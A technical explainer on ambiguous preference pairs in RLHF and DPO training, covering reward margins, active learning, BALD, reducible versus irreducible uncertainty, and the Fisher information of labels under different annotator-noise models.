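# Ambiguous preference pairs in AI alignment: when to discard them and when to seek them out

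## Preference pairs and the two opposite rules for ambiguous ones

Language models learn most of their abilities by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. That training alone does not make a good assistant, so developers add further stages, one of which uses judgments about which of two answers is better. The best-known version of this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, and someone labels it by choosing the better response.

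Developers collect comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because comparing is easier than writing. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier for both people and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The label is only relative, so if both responses are wrong, the annotator picks the less wrong one.

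A preference pair is ambiguous when each response's predicted chance of winning is near one half. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and one response describes the scattering of sunlight while the other describes a reflection of the sea. Nearly every annotator will choose scattering, so the pair is not ambiguous. If both responses explain scattering correctly and one is chattier, annotators will split. One common practice is to drop ambiguous pairs from the training data, and another is to do the opposite and spend the labelling budget on them.

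The annotator who labels a pair may be a person or an AI judge, a language model that compares the two responses. Human labels are expensive. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract costs about half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. AI judges cost far less, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers collected over 1.4 million human comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and rated how much better their choice was on a four-point scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Most training methods ignore such ratings and use only the choice.

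### How a label changes a model

Training needs a link between labels and scores. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden reward r and that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

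A reward model estimates r. Developers usually take a language model, add a small output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and response, and train it on labelled pairs to minimise

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from the reference model, which is normally a copy of the language model from before this stage.

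Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that reinforcement learning with that penalty has a known best solution. If π₀ is the reference model and π the trained one, then at the optimum, for a given prompt, π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z for every response y. Here β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

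r(y) = β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

Z depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference. Putting this reward into the loss above yields the DPO loss, which trains the language model directly on the pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

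In both losses, each pair's update carries a weight equal to one minus the probability that the model already gave to the label.

| Reward of chosen minus reward of rejected | Probability of the label under the model | Loss | Weight on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

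A pair that the model already ranks correctly barely changes it. The largest weights go to contradicted pairs, where the model confidently predicts the opposite of the label. This happens whether the model or the label is wrong.

### External and implicit margins

To find ambiguous pairs, developers need a measure of closeness, and they mostly use one of two margins.

The external margin is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model or judge gives the two responses. If a reward model scores the plain explanation of the blue sky at 2.4 and the chatty one at 2.2, the external margin is 0.2. Since σ(0.2) = 0.55, the plain explanation has about a 55% chance of being preferred, which is close to even. AI judges often use a different scale, such as 1 to 10, where the gap still ranks pairs from close to clear but doesn't convert directly into a probability.

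The implicit margin is computed from the model in training. Each response's implicit reward is β times the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model, and the margin is the difference between the two rewards, which is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. Suppose the reference model gave the plain explanation a log-probability of −120 and the chatty one −100, and after some training the figures are −110 and −105. The log-probability has risen by 10 for the plain response and fallen by 5 for the chatty one. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 1.0 and −0.5, so the implicit margin is 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 0.82.

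So the same pair can be a near tie by its external margin and fairly clear by its implicit one. The implicit margin measures how much training has shifted the model's relative probabilities for the two responses, not which response is now more probable. In the example, the model still gives the chatty response the higher probability. The implicit margin is informative only after some training, because the model and its reference are usually identical when DPO begins, which makes every margin zero and every pair look ambiguous.

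In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare the two margins. They note that earlier selection methods favoured either large external margins or small implicit ones, so one method can rate a pair as good data and another can rate it as bad. In one of their examples, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model's implicit margin for that answer was −5.5. The two margins contradict each other, which is different from the pair being ambiguous. Neither margin is near zero, so a rule about small margins would not catch the pair.

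### Why discard ambiguous pairs, and why seek them out

The argument for discarding ambiguous pairs is that when annotators are almost evenly split, a label is often wrong and can mislead training. If 55 of 100 annotators would choose response A, a single annotator will choose B 45% of the time. The loss doesn't account for this split, so it keeps falling as the model grows more certain of whichever response that one annotator chose.

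Labels become harder to predict as the two responses become more similar. On Meta's safety test set in *Llama 2*, the safety reward model matched 94.3% of labels where annotators had called their choice "significantly better", 76.3% for "better", 65.7% for "slightly better" and 55.3% for "negligibly better / unsure". Annotators also agreed with one another less on similar responses, so a weak reward model cannot fully explain the drop.

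With DPO, training on two nearly identical responses can also lower the probability of both, including the one the annotator chose, an effect called likelihood displacement. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites this effect as a main reason developers filter out small-margin pairs, a practice it describes as common but disputes. For example, the training data for *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), a reward model for images and text, excluded pairs with low-confidence judgments or ambiguous ones, such as "equal quality". *DharmaOCR* (2026), a project on reading text from images, selected pairs whose better response scored at least 900 and led by at least 200 points.

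How much data such a filter removes depends heavily on the threshold. In UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of about 61,000 pairs with scores from AI judges, Pang and colleagues found that roughly half the pairs have a score gap below 1.0. Only 7,387, about one in eight, fall below their threshold of 0.5.

The opposite rule, to seek out ambiguous pairs, comes from active learning, in which the current model decides which unlabelled examples the annotators see next. The reasoning is that a model learns nothing from a label it could already predict. Under the weights in the table, if the model predicts that A will win with probability p, the update has weight 1 − p if A wins and p if B wins. The average weight, by the model's estimate, is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.50 for an even pair and 0.095 when p is 0.95. Labelling the confident pair costs about as much, but the update has about a fifth of the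 weight on average.

Active learning ranks unlabelled pairs by a score called an acquisition rule. A simple one peaks when the predicted probability is 0.5, as in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), which concerns control systems and not language models. For language models, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, recommend spending the budget on the smallest implicit margins. Their model ranked only 54–55% of those pairs correctly, against 61–63% of the pairs with the largest margins, so the close pairs were indeed the ones it had more to learn about. (A reward model stood in for human annotators.)

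Not every active method seeks out ambiguous pairs. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) look for prompts on which the model's output is uncertain, but then choose the pairs with the largest implicit margins, in the hope of catching confident mistakes. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this type in *Random Is Hard to Beat* and found that it gained little or nothing over random choice.

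### The two rules in one pipeline

Suppose a team has 100,000 unlabelled pairs and money to label 10,000. Its reward model scores every pair, and its acquisition rule selects the 10,000 with the smallest margins for labelling. All of these have margins below 0.4, which means a predicted probability between 0.40 and 0.60. Before training, a quality filter that uses the same reward model removes every pair with a margin below 0.4, so it discards all 10,000 labelled pairs.

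Few real pipelines would fail so completely. The team might retrain its reward model on the new labels before filtering, which would increase some margins. But a single label per pair may not shift a prediction by much, and it shifts the prediction towards the label even when the label is wrong, so surviving the filter would be weak evidence of a pair's quality.

In research on active learning, Uy (2026) observes in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* that the potentially most informative examples may also carry the greatest risk of annotation error, though the experiments use tables of measurements rather than preference pairs. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) addresses the unreliability of ambiguous comparisons by proposing queries that are both informative and high-confidence.

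The two rules govern different decisions. An acquisition rule determines which labels to buy before any exist. A filter determines which of the purchased labels to train on, and can use the label itself, a second annotator's opinion or a grade such as "negligibly better". A team can pay for labels on an uncertain pair and then drop the pair because its annotators disagreed, without contradicting itself. Some of this waste is unavoidable, because the team can't know whether annotators will disagree until it has paid for their labels.

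The large pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two approaches can coexist. In the early rounds, the team searched for new pairs similar to those on which its reward model did badly. For each human-verified pair, the search fetched eight similar ones if the model gave the verified label a probability of 0.5 or less, four at 0.55, and one at 0.95. Later, at scale, filters compared existing labels with the judgements of reward models and AI judges, and 26 million of 40 million pairs entered the curated set. These filters check whether the models prefer the labelled response, not how strongly they prefer it. A pair on which the models favour that response by 0.51 to 0.49 can pass, so the filtering mainly affects pairs whose labels the models contradict and need not undo the earlier search.

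Many pipelines lack that safeguard because they use the same margin to buy labels and to filter pairs. The team could then predict most of the filter's decisions before paying for any labels. Buying by implicit margin and filtering by external margin adds a second opinion, but it only partly solves the problem. As Huang and colleagues note, at the optimum of training the implicit margin equals the external margin of the reward that the model is learning, so the better the training goes, the more the two margins agree about which pairs are close. Neither margin shows why a pair is close. A probability near one half may mean that the model hasn't yet learned something every annotator knows, which more labels would fix, or that annotators would disagree however many labels the team bought.

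## Finding out why a pair looks ambiguous

A predicted probability near one half can have at least four causes, and collecting more labels of the same kind will help with only one of them.

A pair may look ambiguous because the reward model hasn't learned the distinction that separates the two responses. Suppose a user asks for Python code that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the original order. One response converts the list to a set, which loses the order, and the other uses a dictionary, which keeps it. A programmer who runs both will choose the dictionary version, but a reward model that is weak at Python may score them equally.

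The two responses may be nearly identical. If one says "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the other says "Canberra is the capital of Australia", annotators have no real reason to choose either, so the label is close to random.

A pair can also look ambiguous because the responses are very different but about equally good. For example, one plan for three days in Rome might give opening hours and ticket prices over four pages, while another leaves out those details but fits on a phone screen. The same annotator might choose the long plan one day and the short one the next.

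Finally, annotators may hold different values. For example, a user might ask what to do about a colleague who pads expense claims. One response recommends reporting the colleague, and the other recommends talking to them privately first. Annotators may split evenly between the two even though each feels sure of the answer.

Contradicted pairs, where the reward model confidently disagrees with the label, are a separate problem from ambiguous ones. If the label favours a response that gives 17 × 6 as 112, and the reward model gives the response with the correct answer, 102, a 98% chance of being preferred, the annotator made a mistake. In other cases, the annotator has caught an error in a fluent answer that the model scores much higher. Contradicted pairs are easy to confuse with ambiguous ones because many filters use a signed margin, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the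 rejected one. A rule that drops every pair with a signed margin below 0.4 removes both near ties at 0.1 and contradicted pairs at −4. Rechecking the label could repair a contradicted pair but would do little for a near tie.

Developers have several diagnostics for telling these cases apart. A single model's margin can identify contradicted pairs, where it is large with the wrong sign, but it cannot distinguish the four causes because it is near zero in all of them. The filtering method Selective DPO ranks pairs by difficulty using held-out loss, which is the loss on a pair that the model did not train on. This loss is high for contradicted pairs, but it cannot distinguish the four causes either, because a prediction of 0.5 gives the same loss whichever response the label favours.

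Four other diagnostics can reveal more. Ensemble spread is the disagreement among several models trained for the same task. Repeated votes are labels from several people for the same pair. Embedding distance is the distance between the two responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent texts, with similar texts close together. The fourth is agreement between independent judges, such as AI judges from different developers. The table shows the reading that each diagnostic would ideally produce.

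| Cause | Ensemble spread | Repeated human votes | Embedding distance | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction not learned | Large | Mostly agree | Small or large | Mostly agree |
| Nearly identical responses | Small | Split | Small | Near even |
| Merits balance | Small | Split | Large | Near even |
| Different values | Small | Split, but each person is consistent | Usually large | Confident, may disagree |
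| Contradicted pair | Small | Show whether the label was a slip | Small or large | Side with the model or the label |

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Uncertainty is reducible, or epistemic, if more labels would remove it, and irreducible, or aleatoric, if no number of labels would. The uncertainty is reducible for the Python pair and irreducible for the pairs about Canberra, Rome and the colleague.

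Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give a definition that makes the difference exact. Let p* be the true distribution of answers and p the model's prediction. Then

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The entropy H(p*) is the irreducible part and measures how evenly the true answers split. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL is the reducible part and measures how far the prediction is from the truth. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a pair. If annotators split evenly, the irreducible part is 1 bit and the reducible part is 0. If they all choose the same response, the irreducible part is 0 and the reducible part is 1 bit. The total is 1 bit in both cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that, in general, no function of a single prediction can separate the two parts, so a rule based only on one model's margin can't separate them either, whatever its threshold.

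*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which concerns models that score the individual steps of a solution, uses "aleatoric" for the entropy of one model's prediction. This can mislead, because by the definition above that entropy mixes both kinds of uncertainty.

Averaging the held-out loss over many pairs doesn't separate the model's error from the irreducible uncertainty of the task. As Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ProbabilityBench*, the expected loss is the sum of the two. An average loss of 0.6 could come from clear pairs that the model predicts badly or from close pairs that it predicts as well as possible. *ProbabilityBench* avoids this problem by simulating cases, such as loan defaults, in which the true probability is known exactly. The true probabilities aren't known for real preference data, but if retraining on more data lowers the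 held-out loss, some of the uncertainty was reducible.

How much uncertainty is irreducible also depends on the information the model receives. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each response has one fixed reward. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, therefore treats uncertainty about the reward as entirely reducible and places all the irreducible uncertainty in the random choice between the two responses, given their rewards. This describes the expense-claims pair poorly, because the choices there aren't purely random. Half the annotators might recommend reporting with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. A model without information about the annotator can do no better than predict 0.5, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If the model also receives the annotator's group, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits.

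*Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea for engineering design, where one person may put cost first and another safety. Its method uses the comparisons to infer groups of people with similar priorities. It can then choose questions to find out which priorities a person holds, or to refine the estimate of how that person trades one goal against another.

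Other disagreements are better resolved by clarifying the prompt than by collecting more labels. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", where the user hasn't named the sport. Asking the user would settle which sport they meant, but extra votes would not. Such cases are probably common in preference data, since *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced most annotator disagreements to factors such as underspecified tasks and response style.

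### BALD and disagreement between models

Several predictions might separate the two kinds of uncertainty even if one can't. This is the idea behind BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*.

BALD starts from the value of a label. Let θ be the model's unknown parameters, D the labels so far, x an unlabelled pair and y the label it would receive. A useful label is one that reduces uncertainty about θ, so the score of x is the expected reduction in entropy:

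score(x) = H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | D, x, y]

This is hard to compute directly, because a language model has billions of parameters and the team would have to update the model for every possible label of every pair. But the joint entropy of θ and y can be written in two ways:

H[θ, y] = H[y] + E_y H[θ | y] = H[θ] + E_θ H[y | θ]

(D and x are left out for brevity.) Rearranging gives H[θ] − E_y H[θ | y] = H[y] − E_θ H[y | θ], so

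score(x) = H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ]

The score is therefore the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In practice, a team approximates the range of plausible parameters with an ensemble. For a preference pair, each entropy comes from a single probability p:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 or 0.1. The table shows the calculation for some two-member ensembles.

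| Members' predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first three ensembles all average 0.5, so a rule based on the average margin would treat them alike. BALD gives a high score only when the members make confident predictions that conflict, because any label would then contradict one of them. The last row shows a limitation of BALD, which gives the pair no score in advance even though a label that contradicted both members would be very informative.

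Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD on artificial data with a block of noisy points along the boundary between two classes. Choosing points by the entropy of the average prediction did poorly, because it ignores the noise. Choosing points on which the members' votes split most evenly also did poorly. Counting votes ignores how confident each member is, so members at 0.51 and 0.49 look as divided as members at 0.99 and 0.01. Across the classification datasets, every alternative needed more labels than BALD on average to reach the same accuracy. Houlsby and colleagues also extended BALD to preference pairs, using hidden scores much as the Bradley-Terry model does. These experiments used Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty can be approximated well. The approximation is much cruder for language models.

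### How well the estimates work in practice

The two halves of the BALD formula often rise and fall together, although they should measure different things. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested twelve methods on a large set of photographs and found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 for the "reducible" and "irreducible" estimates. Confusing images were also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. If preference models behave the same way, BALD will rank pairs in nearly the same order as plain entropy, and genuine ties will be near the top of both rankings.

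Language models show a similar weakness when questions have several correct answers. Tomov and colleagues measured how often an uncertainty estimate correctly ranked two questions by the model's true error, where 0.5 is chance. An ensemble of three different language models scored 0.85–0.87 on trivia questions with a single answer, but 0.50–0.51 and 0.58–0.60 on two sets of ambiguous questions. For example, heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers when the model is asked to name a component of the fire triangle. A model that spreads its probability over the three looks uncertain but has nothing left to learn. On the most ambiguous questions, many estimates ranked the errors in reverse. The drop is too large to dismiss, even though the true answer distributions were estimated from how often facts appear together in Wikipedia, and a question with several answers isn't the same as a preference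 pair.

Their theory also shows that BALD can be high when the average prediction is already perfect. Suppose one ensemble member predicts 1, another predicts 0, and annotators split evenly. The BALD score is the maximum of 1 bit, but the average of 0.5 is correct. Overconfidence makes this more likely in preference training, because members that overfit single noisy labels can become confident in opposite directions about a tie. More labels would correct the individual members without improving their average.

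In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran separate tests for the two kinds of uncertainty in reward models. They reversed a share of the training labels to create irreducible uncertainty, and used unfamiliar test material, including mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese, to create reducible uncertainty. The spread of an ensemble of five reward models did not track the reversed labels. A measure of reducible uncertainty doesn't need to track them, because with enough data all the members should learn the same near-even probability. The more serious failure was that the spread stayed about the same on unfamiliar material as on ordinary chat. Their proposed model gives each response a range of possible rewards, and its uncertainty score rose in both tests. The score is therefore a better warning signal, but a high score doesn't show which kind of uncertainty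 is present.

The ensemble may have failed partly because Sun and colleagues measured spread as the standard deviation of the rewards. A prediction depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. If one member scores two responses 5 and 4 and another scores them 1 and 0, they agree about the pair, yet their rewards for each response differ by 4. *RewardUQ* warns that such offsets can inflate the standard deviation across an ensemble, and adds a training term that keeps rewards centred on zero. Comparing the members' predicted probabilities for the pair, as BALD does, also avoids the problem.

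An ensemble can also miss useful pairs when its members share one language model. Training several complete reward models takes a lot of compute, so Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, trained an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model, called the backbone. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) do the same in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a pipeline for collecting preference data. All the small networks receive the same embeddings from the backbone. If these embeddings don't encode whether a piece of Python code keeps a list in order, none of the networks can learn the difference, and all of them may predict about 0.5. The BALD score is then near zero, so the pair looks the same as a tie, even though a better model would learn something from it.

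The experiments in *RewardUQ* support this concern, though they don't test it directly. The study compared four ways of estimating uncertainty, and none was consistently best. Methods with a frozen backbone did much better when the backbone came from a model already trained to score responses. When it came from a general language model, they did worse than methods that adjust the whole network. Smaller models also gave more predictions near 0.5, so some pairs probably look ambiguous only because the model is small. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the study attributes to greater overconfidence.

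The same study found that predicted probabilities were fairly well calibrated, with an average error below 0.1. Calibration means that about 70% of pairs with a 70% prediction go the predicted way. But good calibration doesn't explain why a prediction is near even. For example, a model that predicts 50% for a hundred pairs with clear winners is perfectly calibrated on them if the first response wins fifty times.

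A separate measure of ambiguity can help. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding such a measure improved predictions of a language model's errors for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure tested. The method needs training examples that people have marked as ambiguous, and most preference datasets lack these labels.

### Evidence from votes, embeddings and other judges

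The most direct way to find out whether people disagree about a pair is to have several of them vote on it, but a few votes are weak evidence. Even if people are split 50–50, three annotators will all choose the same response a quarter of the time. With ten votes on such a pair, the estimated share of people who prefer a given response still has a standard error of 0.16.

Votes are much more useful across a group of pairs. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a set of X-rays for which a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Every scan may be borderline, or half the patients may clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not. One doctor's opinion per scan gives half yes and half no in either case, but two independent opinions per scan can distinguish the cases, because doctors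 often disagree about borderline scans and never about clear ones.

A team can apply this to preference pairs by buying two independent labels for each of, say, 400 pairs that its model scores at about 0.5. That would use 8% of the earlier budget of 10,000 labels. If people are evenly split on every pair, the two labels will differ on about 200 pairs. If every pair is clear to people and the 0.5 scores are the model's error, the labels will differ on almost none.

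Suppose 400 pairs are each labeled twice, and the two labels differ on 120 pairs, or 30%. If a label favors the first response with probability p, two independent labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) is 0.15. If each response wins half the time overall, the total variance of a label is 0.25. About 60% of the variance is therefore irreducible, and the other 40% comes from differences between pairs that a better model could learn. This calculation doesn't require an ensemble, but it describes only the group, not any single pair. The same result could come from 240 pairs that split labelers evenly and 160 on which they are unanimous, or from 400 pairs that all split about 82–18 in either direction. Distinguishing these cases takes more labels per pair.

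Votes also don't show why people disagree. If a team records who gave each label, it can look for patterns. Annotators who recommend reporting the colleague may also choose the stricter response to other workplace questions, which would point to different values. If the same person changes their mind on seeing the pair again, it's more likely that the two responses are about equally good. Asking one AI judge ten times is a poor substitute for asking ten people, because it mainly measures how consistent that judge is. If the judge has a mistaken belief, it may give the same wrong answer every time.

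Embedding distance is good at finding near-duplicates, such as the two sentences about Canberra, but it can't show whether a small difference matters. Two forty-line proofs that differ only by a minus sign have very close embeddings, even when the sign makes one of them wrong. A rule that drops close pairs would therefore discard some of the subtlest distinctions in the data. A large distance doesn't show that one response is better, either. The Rome plans differ greatly but are about equally good.

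Independent judges can catch errors specific to one model. If the reward model gives the Python pair 0.5 and several judges confidently choose the dictionary version, the reward model can probably learn from the pair. But judges from different developers may share mistakes because they are trained on much of the same text. Tomov and colleagues tested an ensemble of three language models from three different companies, and the models' disagreement was still close to useless on ambiguous questions.

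For contradicted pairs, how useful the judges are depends on the kind of error. If they all say that 17 × 6 is 102, a label favoring a different answer is almost certainly a slip. If the reward model overrates a fluent but false explanation, the judges may make the same mistake, and a team that trusts their agreement will throw away a correct label. An expert would have to check the explanation itself.

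## How much a label on an ambiguous pair is worth

A team that knows why a pair looks ambiguous still has to decide whether to pay for its label. The average update weight in the training loss is largest for an even pair, which is a reason to pay, but it doesn't reflect how much the two responses differ. Fisher information measures how much one label, on average, sharpens the estimate of a model's parameters, and it depends on both how even the pair is and how much the responses differ.

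Suppose a reward model scores a response by a weighted sum of features such as accuracy, detail and brevity. Let w be the list of weights, and let x be the features of response A minus those of response B. The difference in reward is then w·x, which will be called the true margin when w holds the true weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins with probability p = σ(w·x). If y is 1 when the annotator chooses A and 0 when the annotator chooses B, the log-probability of the label is

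y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

and its derivative with respect to w is (y − p)x. That derivative equals (1 − p)x when A wins, which has probability p, and −px when B wins, which has probability 1 − p. Fisher information is the average of the derivative times itself:

I = p(1 − p)² xxᵀ + (1 − p)p² xxᵀ = p(1 − p) xxᵀ

With a single feature, xxᵀ is x², but with several it is a matrix (the outer product of x with itself) that encodes both the size and the direction of the difference.

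If two pairs have the same x, the difference in how much information their labels give depends only on p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a pair at p = 0.9. Information from separate labels adds up, and the variance of a good estimate is roughly one divided by the total. With x = 1, a hundred labels on even pairs estimate w with a standard error of 0.20, while a hundred labels at p = 0.9 give a standard error of 0.33. Reaching 0.20 would take about 278 labels at p = 0.9.

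### Why the difference between the responses matters as much as p

Pairs rarely have the same feature difference x. Suppose two pairs both have p = 0.5, but their feature differences have lengths 0.1 and 2. Along those directions, a label on the first pair carries 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 units of information, and a label on the second carries 0.25 × 4 = 1, so it would take 400 labels on the first pair to match one on the second. A rule based on the margin treats both pairs the same. The two sentences about Canberra are like the first pair, and the two plans for Rome are like the second.

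When there is only one feature, p and x are tied together, and the most informative pair is not close at all. With w = 1 the figures are:

| x | p | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

A label is most informative at x = 2.4. Closer pairs differ too little to show how much the feature matters, and at x = 5 the label is almost certain in advance.

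With two or more features, a pair can be even because large differences cancel. Suppose detail and brevity both have a weight of 1, and A has two more units of detail than B and two fewer of brevity. The margin is zero, but the feature difference x is large. A label on this pair helps show whether detail matters more than brevity. It can't show how much the two matter together, because raising both weights equally would leave the pair even. Close pairs are therefore useful for learning how features trade off, but much less useful for learning the overall scale of the rewards.

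The formula has two limits. In a language model that trains all its parameters, x is the difference between the gradients of the two rewards, and it changes during training. The formula also uses the true p, not the predicted one. If the reward model predicts 0.5 for the Python pair but 95% of programmers would choose the dictionary version, the information is only 0.0475, yet the label would help correct a large error. Fisher information describes how precision improves once a model is nearly right, and measures of disagreement such as BALD are better for finding what it hasn't learned.

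### How noise changes the ranking

So far the only randomness has been the kind that the Bradley-Terry model allows for. Annotators also misread, click the wrong button and guess. If an annotator chooses A with probability q when the true margin is m, the information becomes

I = (dq/dm)² / [q(1 − q)] · xxᵀ

The numerator depends on the slope, which is how strongly the choice responds to the margin. The denominator measures how random the label is. Under the Bradley-Terry model the slope is p(1 − p), so the ratio reduces to the earlier formula.

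Now suppose 20% of labels flip at random, whatever the pair. Then q = 0.2 + 0.6p, and the slope falls to 0.6p(1 − p). An even pair still has q = 0.5, and its information is 0.15² / 0.25 = 0.09. At p = 0.9, q is 0.74 and the information is 0.054² / 0.1924, or about 0.015. Both values fall, but the even pair now gives about 6 times as much information as the clear one, up from 2.8 times, because much of the information in a clear pair comes from the rare label for the less popular response. Such labels are 10% of the total without flips, all of them real choices, but 26% with flips, and 18 of those 26 percentage points are errors.

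The ranking reverses if annotators guess whenever the true margin is below some threshold. Inside the threshold q stays at 0.5 however the margin changes, so the slope is zero and so is the information. (Many even votes on a pair could still show that its margin is small, but not which response is better.)

| How annotators choose | Even pair | Pair at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| As the Bradley-Terry model assumes | 0.25 | 0.09 |
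| 20% of labels flip at random | 0.09 | 0.015 |
| Guess below a threshold, Bradley-Terry above it | 0 | 0.09 |

The values are for x of length 1. Much of the dispute between the two rules depends on which row describes the annotators. If the threshold is 0.4 and the predicted margins are right, the team that spent its budget on 10,000 pairs with margins below 0.4 paid for labels that carry no information. If errors are spread evenly over all pairs, it bought the most informative labels available for pairs with a given x. The Python pair is worth labeling under either model of noise, because its true margin is large even though its predicted margin is near zero.

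A team can test how its own annotators label ambiguous pairs. At a true margin of 0.2, annotators should prefer the better response 55% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model, 53% with random flips and 50% with guessing. A thousand labels give a standard error of 1.6 points, which is enough to tell 55% from 50%, but telling 53% from 50% would take several thousand. The team also needs another way to know which response is better, such as a large panel of careful experts.

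Meta's safety results for *Llama 2* are weak evidence that annotators weren't purely guessing. Even on the closest pairs, the safety reward model matched slightly more than half of the labels, which no model could do reliably if the labels were random. But annotators who can't see a difference in quality may still favor, say, the longer response, and a model can learn that habit.

### How much choosing close pairs can save

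Fisher information also gives an estimate of the saving across a whole dataset. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, studied a method that labels the examples closest to the model's decision boundary, where p is near 0.5. Each such label carries 0.25 times xxᵀ. A randomly chosen label carries the average of p(1 − p) times xxᵀ. If the size and direction of x are otherwise unrelated to p, the saving in labels is

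0.25 / average of p(1 − p)

The error rate here is the share of labels that the best model of this type would still get wrong. For a calibrated model, the average of p(1 − p) lies between half the error rate and the full error rate, so the saving from close examples lies between 1/(4 × error rate) and 1/(2 × error rate). That is a factor of 5 to 10 when the error rate is 5%, but at most 1.7 when it is 30%.

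Real data roughly follow this pattern. Across 21 datasets on subjects from healthcare to physics, Mussmann and Liang found a correlation of 0.79 between the saving and one divided by the error. Where the error was below 10%, random choice needed at least three times as many labels. In a simulation with two well-separated clusters, about 200 chosen labels were as useful as 1,000 random ones. When the clusters overlapped heavily, the saving was under 10%.

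This is compatible with the finding that random flips increase the relative value of an even pair, because the errors come from different sources. In Mussmann and Liang's calculation, a high error rate means that many examples are close to even, so random choice already finds plenty of them. If annotators often split, preference data resemble this case, and a perfect method for finding close pairs would still save little.

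The theory assumes that the model is correct near the boundary and that there are very many labels. Both assumptions may fail for a language model, so the formula is better used as a rough upper limit on what to expect than as a forecast.

### Noise conditions and learning rates

Active learning theory studies how quickly errors fall as labels accumulate. In a simple case, the model has only one unknown to find. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response, A, unless it is too much longer than B. If the difference in length is scaled to run from 0 to 1, their preference switches from A to B at an unknown point θ. The ambiguous pairs are the ones near θ.

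If the labels have no noise, the learner can find θ by binary search. It asks about the middle of the scale, discards the half that cannot contain θ, and repeats with the remaining half. This takes ten labels to locate θ to within a thousandth of the scale, compared with about a thousand if the questions are chosen at random.

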